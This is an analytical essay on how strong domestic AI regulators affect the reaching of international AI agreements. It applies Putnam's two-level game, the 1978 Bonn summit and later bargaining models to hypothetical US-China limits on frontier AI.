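# Domestic AI Regulation and International AI Agreements as a Two-Level Game

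## The two-level model and what a strong regulator means

Strong domestic AI regulators could plausibly make it easier or harder for a country to reach AI agreements with other countries. A government that can test AI systems and hold the companies that build them to its rules can make promises abroad and keep them. But a deal must also satisfy every official or lawmaker at home who has the power to refuse it, and strong regulators may add to their number.

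Analyses of questions like this usually start from the two-level game, a model of diplomacy that the American political scientist Robert Putnam introduced in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). A national leader sits at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with party figures, members of parliament, government agencies and interest groups. A foreign government that dislikes the outcome can upset the game, and a leader who fails to satisfy the people at the domestic table risks losing office. As Putnam put it, "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't," so the leader cannot keep telling the two tables different things for long.

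### The Bonn summit of 1978

Energy prices were central to Putnam's main example. In July 1978 the leaders of the United States, West Germany, Japan, France, Britain, Italy and Canada met in Bonn to argue about a sluggish world economy. The American government wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies so that their growth would help weaker countries. Germany and Japan replied that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt led the complaints about American oil imports, which cost about $40 billion a year. The dispute also involved Congress. NZPA-Reuter's *Cautious start for summit* reported that Schmidt and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted President Jimmy Carter to overcome congressional resistance to his plans for cutting the oil bill.

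Germany promised a fiscal stimulus. In the summit's closing declaration, the G7 (1978) leaders said the German delegation would propose measures worth up to 1 percent of gross national product to its legislature by the end of August. Schmidt put the sum at 13 billion marks, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting*. Officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry had privately argued for a stimulus since early 1978, as had people in Schmidt's Social Democratic party and the trade unions, partly because of the 1980 elections. Their opponents were the Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats (the junior coalition party), business, the banks and above all the leadership of the Bundesbank, the central bank. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he was letting foreigners push him into a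 policy he already favoured.

Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda of Japan promised to strive for faster growth, and the minutes show that the other leaders wanted the declaration to include Japan's target of 7 percent. Fukuda had used the figure himself the day before and told them they could quote him on it, but he feared criticism in Japan if the text singled his country out. He finally accepted Carter's wording, which called for growth about 1.5 percentage points above the previous year's. That year's rate was about 5.5 percent, so readers could still work out the target, as Fukuda himself had pointed out. In Japan, business interests, the trade ministry, the Economic Planning Agency and some politicians in the ruling party already wanted a stimulus, but the Ministry of Finance was blocking it. An insider at the Ministry of Finance later attributed the result 70 percent to foreign pressure and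 30 percent to internal politics, while a trade ministry official guessed the split was fifty-fifty.

Carter pledged to let American oil prices, which the government held below the world level, rise to that level by the end of 1980. His main economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy, and according to Putnam, American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder. Carter's closest political aides opposed the policy even after the summit, and Congress had blocked decontrol under Presidents Nixon and Ford as well. Carter still ordered gradual decontrol on his own authority in April 1979, with prices to reach the world level by October 1981, some months later than the declaration had promised and after the presidential election.

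In each capital, a powerful minority wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was losing the domestic argument. Foreign pressure gave its members a reason to reopen that argument, and a package in which the other countries also made concessions. Putnam concluded that foreign pressure could not have produced the accord without these allies, however balanced the package, and that the allies would very probably have kept losing without foreign pressure. He conceded that the second claim is harder to establish, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the pressure, and the two Japanese officials disagreed about how much foreign pressure and domestic politics had each contributed. Bonn was also an unusually successful summit, which Putnam described as the clearest case yet of one that left all the participants happier than when they arrived. It is therefore good evidence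 that international talks can change who wins at home, but poor evidence of how often they do.

### The terms of the model

The Bonn leaders ended their declaration by saying they would now seek "parliamentary and public support" for what they had agreed. Putnam uses different terms for the process before and after that point.

*Level I* is the bargaining between governments that produces a tentative agreement. For example, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, after a September 2026 summit in Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. *Level II* is the bargaining inside each country over whether to accept and carry out the agreement. For the incident channel, that would include any argument in Washington over what American companies must disclose to officials and what those officials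 may pass on to Beijing.

The two levels overlap in time, despite their numbering. Governments consult at home before they negotiate, and they may drop a proposal because they expect it to fail domestically. Putnam's example is the arms-for-hostages exchange that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted in the 1980s. The talks collapsed once they became public, without any vote.

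*Ratification* is any domestic decision, formal or informal, that is needed to endorse or implement an agreement. The US Senate's two-thirds vote to approve treaties is a formal example. Ratification does not require a democracy. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty. Ratification can also fail informally, as when a government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and labour unions withhold the cooperation it depends on. In AI, ratification would fail in the same way if governments agreed to create an incident channel that relied on developers' reports and the developers declined to send any.

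Putnam's broad definition of ratification suits AI, where much diplomacy ends in understandings rather than treaties. In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. Whatever the two militaries do, or fail to do, to turn the agreement into orders is ratification in Putnam's sense. But the definition is broad enough that an analyst can call almost any disappointing agreement a failure of ratification after the fact. A fair test therefore has to name beforehand whose consent the agreement needed.

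Level II players can only accept or reject the text. Any amendment reopens Level I, because the other side has to agree to it. This rule underlies the model's central concept, the *win-set*, which is the set of all possible agreements that would gain the necessary domestic approval in a given country. Suppose American lawmakers would accept an exchange of incident warnings and a ban on AI systems launching nuclear weapons, but would never accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres. The American win-set would then include an agreement on the warnings and the ban, but no agreement that allowed the inspectors. Two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely, other things being equal. The size of a win-set depends on domestic coalitions, approval procedures and the negotiators' tactics.

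People at home compare a proposal with the *no-agreement outcome*, which is what happens without a deal, and not with the deal they would have liked. Putnam quotes a congresswoman, Lynn Martin, who supported the American tax bill of 1986 despite her worries about it because the alternative was no tax reform, not a perfect bill. For a proposed limit on the training of very large AI models, the no-agreement outcome is a race without limits. An executive who expects to win the race gives up little by rejecting the proposal, but an official who expects the race to end in a system that nobody can control gives up a great deal, and so may vote for a text that both of them consider bad.

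Agreements can also fail after both sides have accepted them. In *voluntary defection*, a government that could keep its promise chooses to break it, for example by signing a limit on training runs and secretly exceeding it. In *involuntary defection*, a government breaks its promise because domestic approval or implementation fails. A president might promise foreign inspectors access to data centres in good faith, but a court could then keep them out. This kind of failure occurred after the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, when Congress refused to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, as American negotiators had agreed to do.

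A leader who cheats and one who cannot deliver can look alike from outside, and the cheat has every reason to blame parliament. Threats and monitoring may deter cheating, but they do not help a leader who lacks the votes to approve a deal or the staff to carry it out. At Bonn, the other leaders kept asking whether Carter could get his energy promises through at home. The accord contained no safeguards against his taking the gains without keeping those promises, even though the Germans and the Japanese enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before he acted on oil prices.

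### Who sits at the domestic table on AI

Legislatures are the obvious Level II players because they approve treaties and pass the laws and budgets needed to carry out agreements short of a treaty. Security agencies (defence ministries, intelligence services and export control offices) have a say over anything that would let a rival closely inspect American or Chinese systems. In Putnam's account of the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department felt most strongly about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. A government that lets each agency set the position on its own issue ends up with a package no foreign government can accept. On AI, a defence ministry might set the terms on military use and a trade ministry those on chips.

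AI companies matter more than most industries do in most negotiations because they have the models, the records of what the models did, and many of the people who can interpret either. They may also take part in domestic negotiations in several countries. Putnam observed that home and host governments would both privately consult a mining company about the same concession, and a developer that sells its models in the United States, the European Union and Britain is in a similar position. The public influences negotiations through elections and opinion, usually late and sometimes decisively. In China, the legislature matters less and the party leadership, ministries and military matter more, but somebody there still has to agree to carry out a promise.

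Regulators fit less neatly on this list because they have two roles. They are players with their own views and sometimes the legal power to refuse, but a government would also rely on them to keep most of the promises it could make about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A strong regulator could therefore obstruct ratification or make it possible, depending partly on what "strong" means.

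### Three meanings of "strong"

Putnam objected to explaining foreign policy by "state strength", as scholars of his time often did. He argued that strength was hard to measure and that the explanation risked becoming circular, because if a strong state is defined as one that gets its way at home, its strength cannot explain why it does. "Strong" is also ambiguous in the debate about AI regulators, where people use it for at least three separate properties.

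*Regulatory stringency* is how much a country's rules demand of AI developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stringent rule under which only developers who submit to oversight could acquire the large number of advanced chips that a frontier training run requires.

*Regulatory capacity* is a state's ability to test AI systems, monitor developers and enforce its rules. The end goal of that same proposal is a government that knows of every frontier training run on its territory and has assessed the risks of each. A parliament can demand this quickly, but achieving it takes engineers, tests, reporting lines and several years. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly treats a country's readiness for AI as a combination of many capacities that no single law can supply.

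*Regulatory independence* is how far a regulator can decide without the approval of political leaders or industry.

A country can have stringent AI regulation, technical capacity or an independent regulator without having all three, as three imaginary examples show. The first country bars companies from releasing a frontier model before the state has tested it, but gives the job to a dozen lawyers who cannot run the tests and whose minister can overrule them. Its regulation is stringent, but its regulator lacks capacity and independence. The second employs two hundred engineers who can analyze any model in detail, but no law obliges companies to hand one over, and the engineers answer to the prime minister's office. It has technical capacity but lacks stringent regulation and independence. The third has an independent commission whose members no politician can dismiss, but the commission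 only publishes voluntary guidelines. Journalists could describe any of the three as having a strong AI regulator, but each country would bring something different to a negotiation.

Real countries show at least part of this pattern. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from a programme co-led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The new channel between Washington and Beijing would presumably draw on this sort of information, though a shortage across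 the 24 countries does not prove that there is one in those two.

The components of such an index limit what it can show about the link between regulators and agreements. The World Internet Conference counts international cooperation as part of a country's readiness. If a researcher found that countries with high readiness also sign more agreements, some of that correlation would arise because both measures include cooperation. The definition of readiness also omits regulators' independence from politicians and industry.

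The capacity to regulate AI companies at home differs from the capacity to verify a treaty. A domestic regulator has legal authority over the companies it oversees but little reach abroad, while a body that verifies a treaty has to satisfy governments that do not trust one another. A country might therefore know exactly what its own developers are doing but be unable to prove it to a rival. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of controls built into AI chips and the systems around them, treats domestic regulation and agreements between two states as separate situations with substantially different needs.

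Confusing these meanings leads to bad inferences. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States is more likely to seize a rare opening for international cooperation if it already has governance practices that demonstrably work. That claim is about capacity, which the paper prefers to build through private governance organisations, so it does not support the idea that stricter laws or a more powerful state agency would help. Independence raises a different problem, because its effect on cooperation seems to vary. Putnam thought that shielding central banks from domestic politics makes monetary cooperation easier, since central bankers can then strike deals with one another. But in his account of Bonn, Schmidt had to get around the leaders of the Bundesbank, among others. Independence seems to help when the independent body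 negotiates the deal or favours it, and to hurt when a leader needs the consent of a body that opposes it.

Scenario writers can sort possible futures of AI along a scenario axis, an uncertain factor that ranges between two extremes, such as regulatory capacity from weak to strong. If capable domestic regulation reliably comes with international agreements, one axis can represent both. Otherwise, a single axis leaves out futures in which countries regulate well at home but agree on nothing abroad, or sign agreements that none of them can carry out.

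## How domestic approval widens, narrows and tilts a deal

The need for domestic approval affects whether two governments can reach a deal and which of them gets the better terms. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating shared limits on frontier AI, on a scale of strictness from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete halt). The American negotiators want the loosest limits they can get, and the Chinese negotiators want the strictest. Anything from 20 to 60 could win domestic approval in the United States, and anything from 40 to 80 could in China, so a deal has to fall between 40 and 60. The logic would be the same if the two countries swapped positions.

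Now suppose American approval stops at 50, perhaps because the deal needs a larger majority in the Senate. The feasible range shrinks to 40–50. This rules out the deals the Chinese negotiators liked best, so the change favours the American side. If the negotiators always split the difference, the agreed limit falls from 50 to 45. But if American approval stops at 35, the win-sets no longer overlap and there is no deal.

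Putnam drew the same situation as a line with a player at each end. Each player's best outcome is at its own end, and its limit, the least favourable outcome it could still get ratified, lies somewhere along the line. A stricter ratification rule moves that limit towards the player's own end. A small move removes the outcomes in the overlap that are worst for that player, and a larger one removes the whole overlap, leaving the negotiators deadlocked. In the example, the American limit moves this way from 60 to 50 and then to 35. Putnam's historical case of deadlock is the Falkland Islands dispute between Britain and Argentina. One side or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap, war became almost inevitable.

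Putnam argued that the size of a win-set depends on the preferences and coalitions of people at home, the institutions through which they approve a deal, and the negotiators' strategies.

### Domestic preferences and coalitions

People accept fewer deals when they would lose little if negotiations failed. Putnam compared them to workers deciding whether to strike, who can take the risk more easily if their family has a second wage. He expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have smaller win-sets than small, open economies, and therefore to sign fewer agreements and bargain harder over those they sign. In the example, an accident that made an unlimited AI race look more dangerous might raise the American limit from 60 to 70, even if nobody liked restrictions on AI any more than before.

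The kind of disagreement at home also matters. On some issues everyone wants the same thing and differs only over how much to risk for it. No American senator, for example, is likely to complain that an arms treaty cuts the other side's weapons too deeply. The objectors are hawks who think the negotiator should have held out for more, and the more of them there are, the harder it is to reach a deal. On other issues people want opposite things. In 1919, some American opponents of the Treaty of Versailles thought it was too harsh on the losing countries, while others thought it was too lenient. A negotiator cannot satisfy both groups by winning more abroad, but may find that one of them agrees with the foreign government, as happened at Bonn.

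Division of this second sort can make a deal easier, as Putnam showed with simple arithmetic. Two AI agreements might be possible, one that caps the size of training runs and one that relies on inspections. In a divided country, 45 percent of voters want the cap but would rather have no deal than inspections. Another 45 percent want inspections but would rather have no deal than the cap. The remaining 10 percent like inspections best but would take the cap over nothing. In a yes-or-no vote, either agreement would win 55 percent, so both are in the win-set. In a more united country, 90 percent want the cap and would reject inspections, while the same 10 percent would accept either. The cap would win unanimously, but inspections would win only 10 percent. A foreign government that could accept only inspections would get a deal with the divided country but not with the united one.

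The example also shows why it can be a mistake to settle a country's position before the talks begin. In the divided country, inspections would beat the cap by 55 to 45 in a head-to-head vote. If the legislature made that result a binding instruction, it would rule out the cap, even though a majority would have approved it and it might have been the only version the other country could accept.

However, the result depends on majority rule. If ratification takes two-thirds, neither agreement passes in the divided country, because each has only 55 percent support, while the cap still passes easily in the united one. The argument that domestic division helps diplomacy is therefore weakest for formal American treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

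Win-sets also depend on who takes part in ratification. Groups with a lot at stake fight hardest, which is one reason Putnam thought domestic politics mattered more in trade talks than in monetary ones. Publicity tends to shrink the win-set by bringing in people who worry less about the talks failing. That happened on both sides of the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, and it helps explain why diplomats like secrecy. President Woodrow Wilson instead sought publicity in 1919, when he toured the United States to rouse support for the Versailles treaty, but he failed to get it ratified.

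### Institutions and the autonomy of the state

The effect of approval rules is clearest in the US Senate, where 34 of the 100 members can block a treaty. Carter complained in his memoirs that many treaties never come up for consideration because of this. Putnam thought the American separation of powers gives US negotiators more bargaining power but leaves less room for cooperation and makes other governments warier of dealing with them.

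Congress has sometimes changed the rules to reassure foreigners. After refusing to abolish the American Selling Price, it passed a 1974 trade act that guaranteed a straight yes-or-no vote on future trade deals. The act also set up committees of business representatives who dealt directly with the negotiators and could see what trade-offs their demands involved. Informal practices affect the size of a win-set too. Strict party discipline enlarges a win-set because the leader can count on more votes. Japan's habit of seeking a broad consensus before acting makes its win-set smaller. Some deals need several layers of approval. When the European Community negotiated over farm trade, all member governments had to agree, and each needed support at home.

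An AI regulator with the legal power to refuse an agreement would be another *veto player*, a person or body that must consent before policy can change or an agreement can take effect. If preferences stay the same, an extra veto player can never add a deal to the win-set, but it may not remove any that matter. Suppose the US regulator would accept any limit from 10 to 70. Its veto changes nothing, because the rest of American politics already insists on 20 to 60. If the regulator would instead reject anything above 50, its veto narrows the feasible range to 40 to 50 and helps the American negotiators.

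A regulator might also object that a deal is too weak. If it insisted on a limit of at least 45, the feasible range would be 45 to 60, which would rule out the deals the American negotiators liked best. Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* (2007) that smaller win-sets can exclude good outcomes as well as bad ones, so it is not obvious that they help the negotiator.

Putnam argued that state autonomy, the freedom of a country's central decision-makers from the people they answer to, has two effects. It gives the decision-makers a larger win-set, which makes agreement more likely, but it also weakens their bargaining position because they have fewer domestic obstacles to point to. An entrenched dictatorship's diplomats cannot say as credibly as a democracy's that the public would never accept a concession. In the example, a president who could ignore Congress might accept limits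 of up to 75. The feasible range would then be 40 to 75, and splitting the difference would produce a limit of 57.5, further from what the American negotiators wanted than the original 50.

This claim is about the autonomy of the leaders who negotiate. An independent AI regulator whose consent the president needs would reduce that autonomy.

### Negotiators' strategies

Every negotiator wants the other side's win-set to be as large as possible, but has mixed feelings about their own. A large win-set makes a deal easier to reach, but also makes it easier for the other side to extract concessions. A leader can look tough by stirring up the public against concessions to foreign governments, but may then be unable to calm people down when it is time to compromise. Preparing the public for a compromise can weaken the leader's bargaining position, because the foreign government can see it happening.

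Ideally, a negotiator would persuade the other side that the proposed deal is certain to win domestic approval, but that a deal slightly better for the other side would fail. Putnam calls a win-set with such a sharp edge "kinky". The American negotiators in the example would want Beijing to believe that Congress would approve a limit of 45 but not 46. Carter managed something like this before the Bonn summit, partly by sending Senator Robert Byrd to Germany. Schmidt came to believe that decontrol of oil prices was politically possible by 1981 but not immediately.

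Negotiators also have their own preferences and can in effect veto a deal. According to the best evidence Putnam could find, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, and Britain and France would have accepted those reservations. Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." The range of deals that governments can reach may thus be much narrower than the overlap between their win-sets.

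A negotiator who wants to widen a win-set can offer *side-payments*, benefits that win over particular doubters. The Carter White House offered wavering senators inducements such as public works projects to get the Panama Canal Treaty ratified. Putnam pointed out that the value of a side-payment from abroad for ratification depends on the votes it changes, not on its value to the whcountry as a whole. A trade concession that benefits the whole country, or pleases a legislator who already supports free trade, may do less for ratification than a smaller one that matters to an undecided legislator. Negotiators on opposite sides often help each other find such concessions, since both want the final deal to pass.

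*Synergistic linkage* changes the domestic vote by adding an option that domestic politics alone could not provide. Suppose most American lawmakers oppose limits on training large AI models, but some oppose them only because Chinese developers would carry on without limits. An international agreement can secure Chinese restraint, which no bargain within Congress can do. Those lawmakers may then vote for the same domestic limits they had rejected, even though their preferences have not changed. Putnam expected such linkages to become more common as countries grew more interdependent, because there would be more things that each could get only from the others.

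*Reverberation* occurs when pressure or opinion from abroad shifts the balance at home. People may go along with foreigners because offending them would hurt their own interests in the long run. They may also change their minds, especially when the issue is uncertain and the message comes from somebody they trust. In 1978 one reluctant German came to support a stimulus after even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, had backed coordinated action. Foreign pressure can also provoke a backlash. Putnam thought this less common than helpful reverberation, because foreigners tend to keep quiet when they expect a backlash. He thought it more likely when the public sees the source as an adversary. He also expected persuasion to work better between countries with close relations, and better in economic talks than in military ones. By those criteria, a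 British or Japanese appeal for AI limits should win more support in Washington than a Chinese one.

Linkage and reverberation complicate the numerical example. If the talks can change what people at home will accept, an analyst cannot fix the American range at 20 to 60 before analysing the negotiation. Putnam concluded that the two levels could not be modelled independently. Most mathematical work on his theory has nevertheless concentrated on a narrower question that is easier to state precisely.

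### Does a negotiator with tied hands get a better deal?

The *Schelling conjecture* holds that a negotiator who is visibly constrained at home gets better terms abroad. It is named after the American economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator's power often rests on a "manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". He imagined a US executive bound by a law that Congress clearly will not reconvene in time to change. The foreign government can see that the executive cannot concede, so it has to make the concessions itself. Schelling added that this tactic can produce stalemate if the fixed position is more than the other side can accept.

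Putnam extended the idea from laws to win-sets in general, including constraints the negotiator did not choose. During the Panama talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that any treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. In the 1954 negotiations with Yugoslavia over the city of Trieste, Italy's weak government said it might lose the next election without a concession. A British negotiator recalled that this card "almost always took a trick". These stories are suggestive, but they cannot show what terms the same governments would have got without the constraint. Later scholars used game theory to work out when the argument holds.

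The effect of domestic constraints depends heavily on who is uncertain about them. Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, distinguished a foreign government's uncertainty about a country's politics from the negotiator's own. Suppose the US president knows Congress will approve nothing above 50, but the Chinese government does not. The president can refuse anything higher, so Congress will approve whatever she signs. Iida found that in this situation domestic constraints may or may not improve the negotiator's bargaining power, but do not make ratification difficult. Now suppose the president does not know whether Congress's limit is 50 or 42. If she signs at 45, Congress may reject the deal. Iida found that ratification can fail when the uncertainty is domestic, although a constrained negotiator may still do better on average than an unconstrained one.

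Putnam linked small win-sets directly to a higher risk of involuntary defection. In a footnote, he conceded that this assumed some uncertainty, since negotiators who knew the win-sets would never propose a deal that was going to fail. Iida showed that it also matters who is uncertain.

Elections are one source of domestic uncertainty. In *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, Milner and Rosendorff (1997) modelled an executive who negotiates a trade deal that a legislature must then approve. Without elections, a hawkish legislature (one that wants more protection from imports) helps the executive extract concessions, provided it is not too hawkish. This agrees with the numerical example, in which a limit of 50 helped the Americans and a limit of 35 left them with nothing. Milner and Rosendorff then added an election, which left the executive unsure what the legislature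 would want when the deal came up for approval. In that version, deeper divisions between executive and legislature make ratification more likely to fail, the expected outcome is more protectionist, and the executive has less influence over the foreign country. Domestic opposition is no longer the bargaining asset that Schelling described, because the executive cannot tell exactly what will satisfy it.

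These models usually constrained only one side. In an AI agreement both governments would have to satisfy people at home, so Tarar (2001), *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, is closer to this case. Tarar found that when one negotiator is under a high constraint and the other under only a low or medium one, the highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither had been constrained, and the other gets a worse one. The effect of a government's constraint therefore depends on how constrained its counterpart is. When the two sides lack full information, a high constraint sometimes remains an advantage, but the opposite of Schelling's prediction can also occur. Tarar also found an equilibrium (a stable pattern of play in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone) where agreement comes so late that both sides are worse off than they would have been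 with no constraints.

Private information is likely to be a serious problem in AI talks. A negotiator usually knows more about politics at home than foreigners do, and gains by exaggerating the obstacles. But doubts about ratification also make an agreement worth less to the other side. Putnam argued that the other side will then demand more generous side-payments, and may pretend to have doubts to get them. Anyone can look up the US Senate's voting rule, but Washington would find it much harder to check a Chinese official's claim that the military would never accept inspectors.

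If constraints are useful, leaders should seek them out. In *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, Mo (1995) asked when a negotiator would willingly give a domestic agent a veto over the deal. If the foreign government is unsure what the negotiator wants, the negotiator will withhold the veto from an agent whose preferences are too far from the negotiator's own. This excludes only agents with extreme preferences. Mo found that a surprisingly wide range of others would get a veto, partly because granting one conveys information to the foreign government that the negotiator could not convey otherwise.

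Putnam mostly took domestic institutions as given, whereas Mo treated the veto as the negotiator's choice. A president might promise that no AI agreement will take effect until the national regulator has approved it. On Mo's account, that could be a sensible tactic if the regulator's views are not extreme. The account is less useful for understanding a regulator whose veto already exists in law, because the president did not choose its preferences.

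The effect of a ratification constraint also depends on whom the leader represents. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, found that the constraint benefits a leader with a national constituency, such as an elected president. In the parliamentary version of the model, where the leader cares about what the deal brings to a local constituency, the constraint can hurt the leader. Humphreys traced this harm to a further assumption, that legislators receive a fixed payoff if they refuse to ratify. Without that payoff, the constraint has no effect on the parliamentary leader.

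### Ratifiers who can wait

In most of this work, the legislature can only accept or reject a deal, and it accepts any deal it prefers to no agreement. On that view, a legislature that would accept any feasible deal over no deal has no influence on the terms. Humphreys thought this unrealistic, since a rejected deal often goes back to the negotiators. In his model, everyone, including the ratifier, prefers every possible deal to permanent disagreement but dislikes delay. The negotiators take turns making proposals, and the ratifier can reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one in the next round.

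A ratifier who is more patient than the negotiators can get the home side a larger share. As a special case, suppose two negotiators are dividing a dollar, and the home ratifier receives a small fraction of whatever the home negotiator gets. Both negotiators value a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today. With no ratifier, and with the foreign negotiator proposing first, Humphreys's formula gives the home side about 47 cents. A ratifier who values next round's dollar at 95 cents would refuse that offer, because she knows the home negotiator's own proposal will be better. The foreign negotiator then has to offer about 66 cents to get the deal through. If the ratifier received nothing from the home side's share, she would gain nothing by holding out, and the offer would stay at 47 cents.

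Humphreys found that this effect holds for a very general class of games, which supports Schelling's conclusion in cases where Putnam's mechanism is absent. The leverage in these cases comes from the ratifier's willingness to wait, since no deal has dropped out of the win-set.

The exceptions arise when negotiators are very impatient and only a narrow range of splits is efficient, as when both sides do better by avoiding any split of a dollar that gives one of them less than 40 cents. In one of Humphreys's examples, the ratifier's presence lowers both negotiators' payoffs, from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7. One negotiator has to make a concession that the ratifier likes but that the other negotiator dislikes even more. AI talks might have this problem if both governments were in a hurry to agree after an accident and neither gained from pushing the other to an extreme.

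He also allowed deals to cover several issues at once, which helps show what sort of domestic disagreement is useful to a negotiator. Suppose that Washington and Beijing disagree about how strict the limits should be but both want a channel for reporting incidents. An American ratifier who wants stricter limits than the president does improves the president's bargaining position. A ratifier who dislikes the incident channel doesn't, because China can win that ratifier's vote by weakening the channel, which the president wanted. So even when the Schelling conjecture holds, only some kinds of domestic opposition help a negotiator.

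Humphreys's argument assumes that delay harms the ratifier but that permanent failure to reach an agreement would harm it more. Some opponents of an AI agreement may prefer no agreement to any that the other side would sign. For them, the ordinary logic of win-sets applies instead.

### Supermajorities and elections

In Putnam's account, a two-thirds rule shrinks the win-set. *Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo, 2024) gives another reason why it might also improve the terms for the side that has it. In its model, two groups bargain over a fixed surplus, each with its own ratification threshold, and a group's total share rises with its threshold. Sethi gave an example in the Marriner S. Eccles Institute's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*. Under simple majority rule, Canada could offer the United States a treaty that was good for only 26 of the 50 states. Under a two-thirds rule, Canada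 would have to satisfy 34 and would have less scope to play the states off against one another.

Delegation has the opposite effect. If a country leaves the bargaining to a small committee, the members outside it know they cannot shape a better deal, so they settle for less. The Marriner S. Eccles Institute illustrates both effects with a 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico. Texas gained water from the Rio Grande, while Mexico received more from the Colorado River, on which California's farmers relied. A Texan senator chaired the committee that handled important parts of the negotiation, which may have let Mexico favour Texas to California's disadvantage. But the treaty needed votes from 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could go.

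A model of how to divide a fixed surplus is little help in judging whether a stricter threshold makes talks collapse. Water and money can be shared out in small amounts until enough states are satisfied, but there is no obvious concession that would win over a senator who objects in principle to foreign inspectors in data centres. The model's results can also be fragile. An earlier version by Sethi and Yoo found that smaller groups extract more, and concluded that dictatorships have an innate advantage over democracies, which is the reverse of Putnam's view. In the published version, group size makes no difference.

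Many agreements never face a formal vote, and leaders worry about the next election instead. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models a foreign power that offers terms to a country led by either a dove or a hawk. The dove would accept mild or harsh terms, while the hawk would accept only mild ones if the deal itself were the only consideration. After an election, a hawk who inherits harsh terms can get better ones by credibly threatening to walk away, but a dove cannot because everyone knows the dove would rather keep the deal.

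If voters look ahead to what each candidate would do next, their choice depends on the terms the country already has. If the terms are mild, neither candidate would walk away from them, so the hawk's toughness wins no votes. If they are harsh, voters have a reason to elect the hawk to renegotiate them. Melnick and Smith found that a hawk who wants to stay in office may therefore turn down a deal that would benefit both countries or, in extreme cases, accept worse terms than a dove would. The usual expectation that hawks get better deals holds only under certain assumptions about how voters judge their leaders.

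### What the evidence has to supply

Although the models reach different conclusions, they agree that the Schelling conjecture holds most reliably when the domestic constraint is moderate, the foreign government can verify it, and the negotiator knows what will pass. None of them supports the simpler claim that more domestic opposition always brings better terms, or the claim that it always makes agreement less likely, which Putnam's own voting example refutes.

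It is hard to tell which model fits AI, because the answer depends on how much each government's supporters fear the no-agreement outcome, how well leaders understand their own legislatures and agencies, and whether those bodies object that limits are too strict or too weak. These facts can't be derived from the models, and they can change during a negotiation.

The models also largely leave out regulatory capacity. In Humphreys's game, for instance, a deal takes effect as soon as the ratifier approves it, and nobody has to check that developers comply. The models therefore cannot show whether a capable regulator's help in carrying out agreements outweighs the loss of any deals it vetoes. The answer depends on how often agreements fail for lack of consent and how often because nobody can carry them out.

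## The case that strong domestic regulators make agreements harder

A strong regulator can make it harder for an AI agreement to win the approval it needs. It may refuse the deal, or defend existing rules that politicians are afraid to reopen. If it protects people well at home, they may see less need for a treaty. If it restricts the country's developers before talks begin, negotiators may have fewer concessions to offer.

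### A floor under the talks

In the earlier example, the United States would approve any limit on AI from 20 to 60 and China any limit from 40 to 80, so a deal had to fall between 40 and 60. If Congress passes a law that forbids any limit weaker than 50, the feasible range shrinks to 50–60. If Congress sets the floor at 65 instead, the American win-set is empty, because AI companies and security hawks still refuse anything above 60. The United States then cannot sign a deal, however flexible the other country is.

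Congress could pass a floor of 65 even when the floor's opponents can block any treaty above 60, because a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate and an ordinary law needs fewer. Congress might also have acted just after an accident, when the companies had little influence, and left the law in place once the fear faded. And some hawks might tolerate a strict limit that Congress can repeal next year, but not the same limit in a treaty with China.

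An agency can set a floor for agreements, just as a statute can. If an AI agreement cannot take effect until the regulator certifies that it is safe, the regulator's minimum becomes the floor. This veto depends on the regulator's independence, because a president can overrule or replace an official who answers to the White House, whereas a floor written into law depends only on the law's stringency. Neither requires much capacity, since a few lawyers who cannot test a model can still read a treaty and find that it breaks the law.

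The American regulatory floor is hypothetical. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) describes an approach that relies on companies to regulate themselves.

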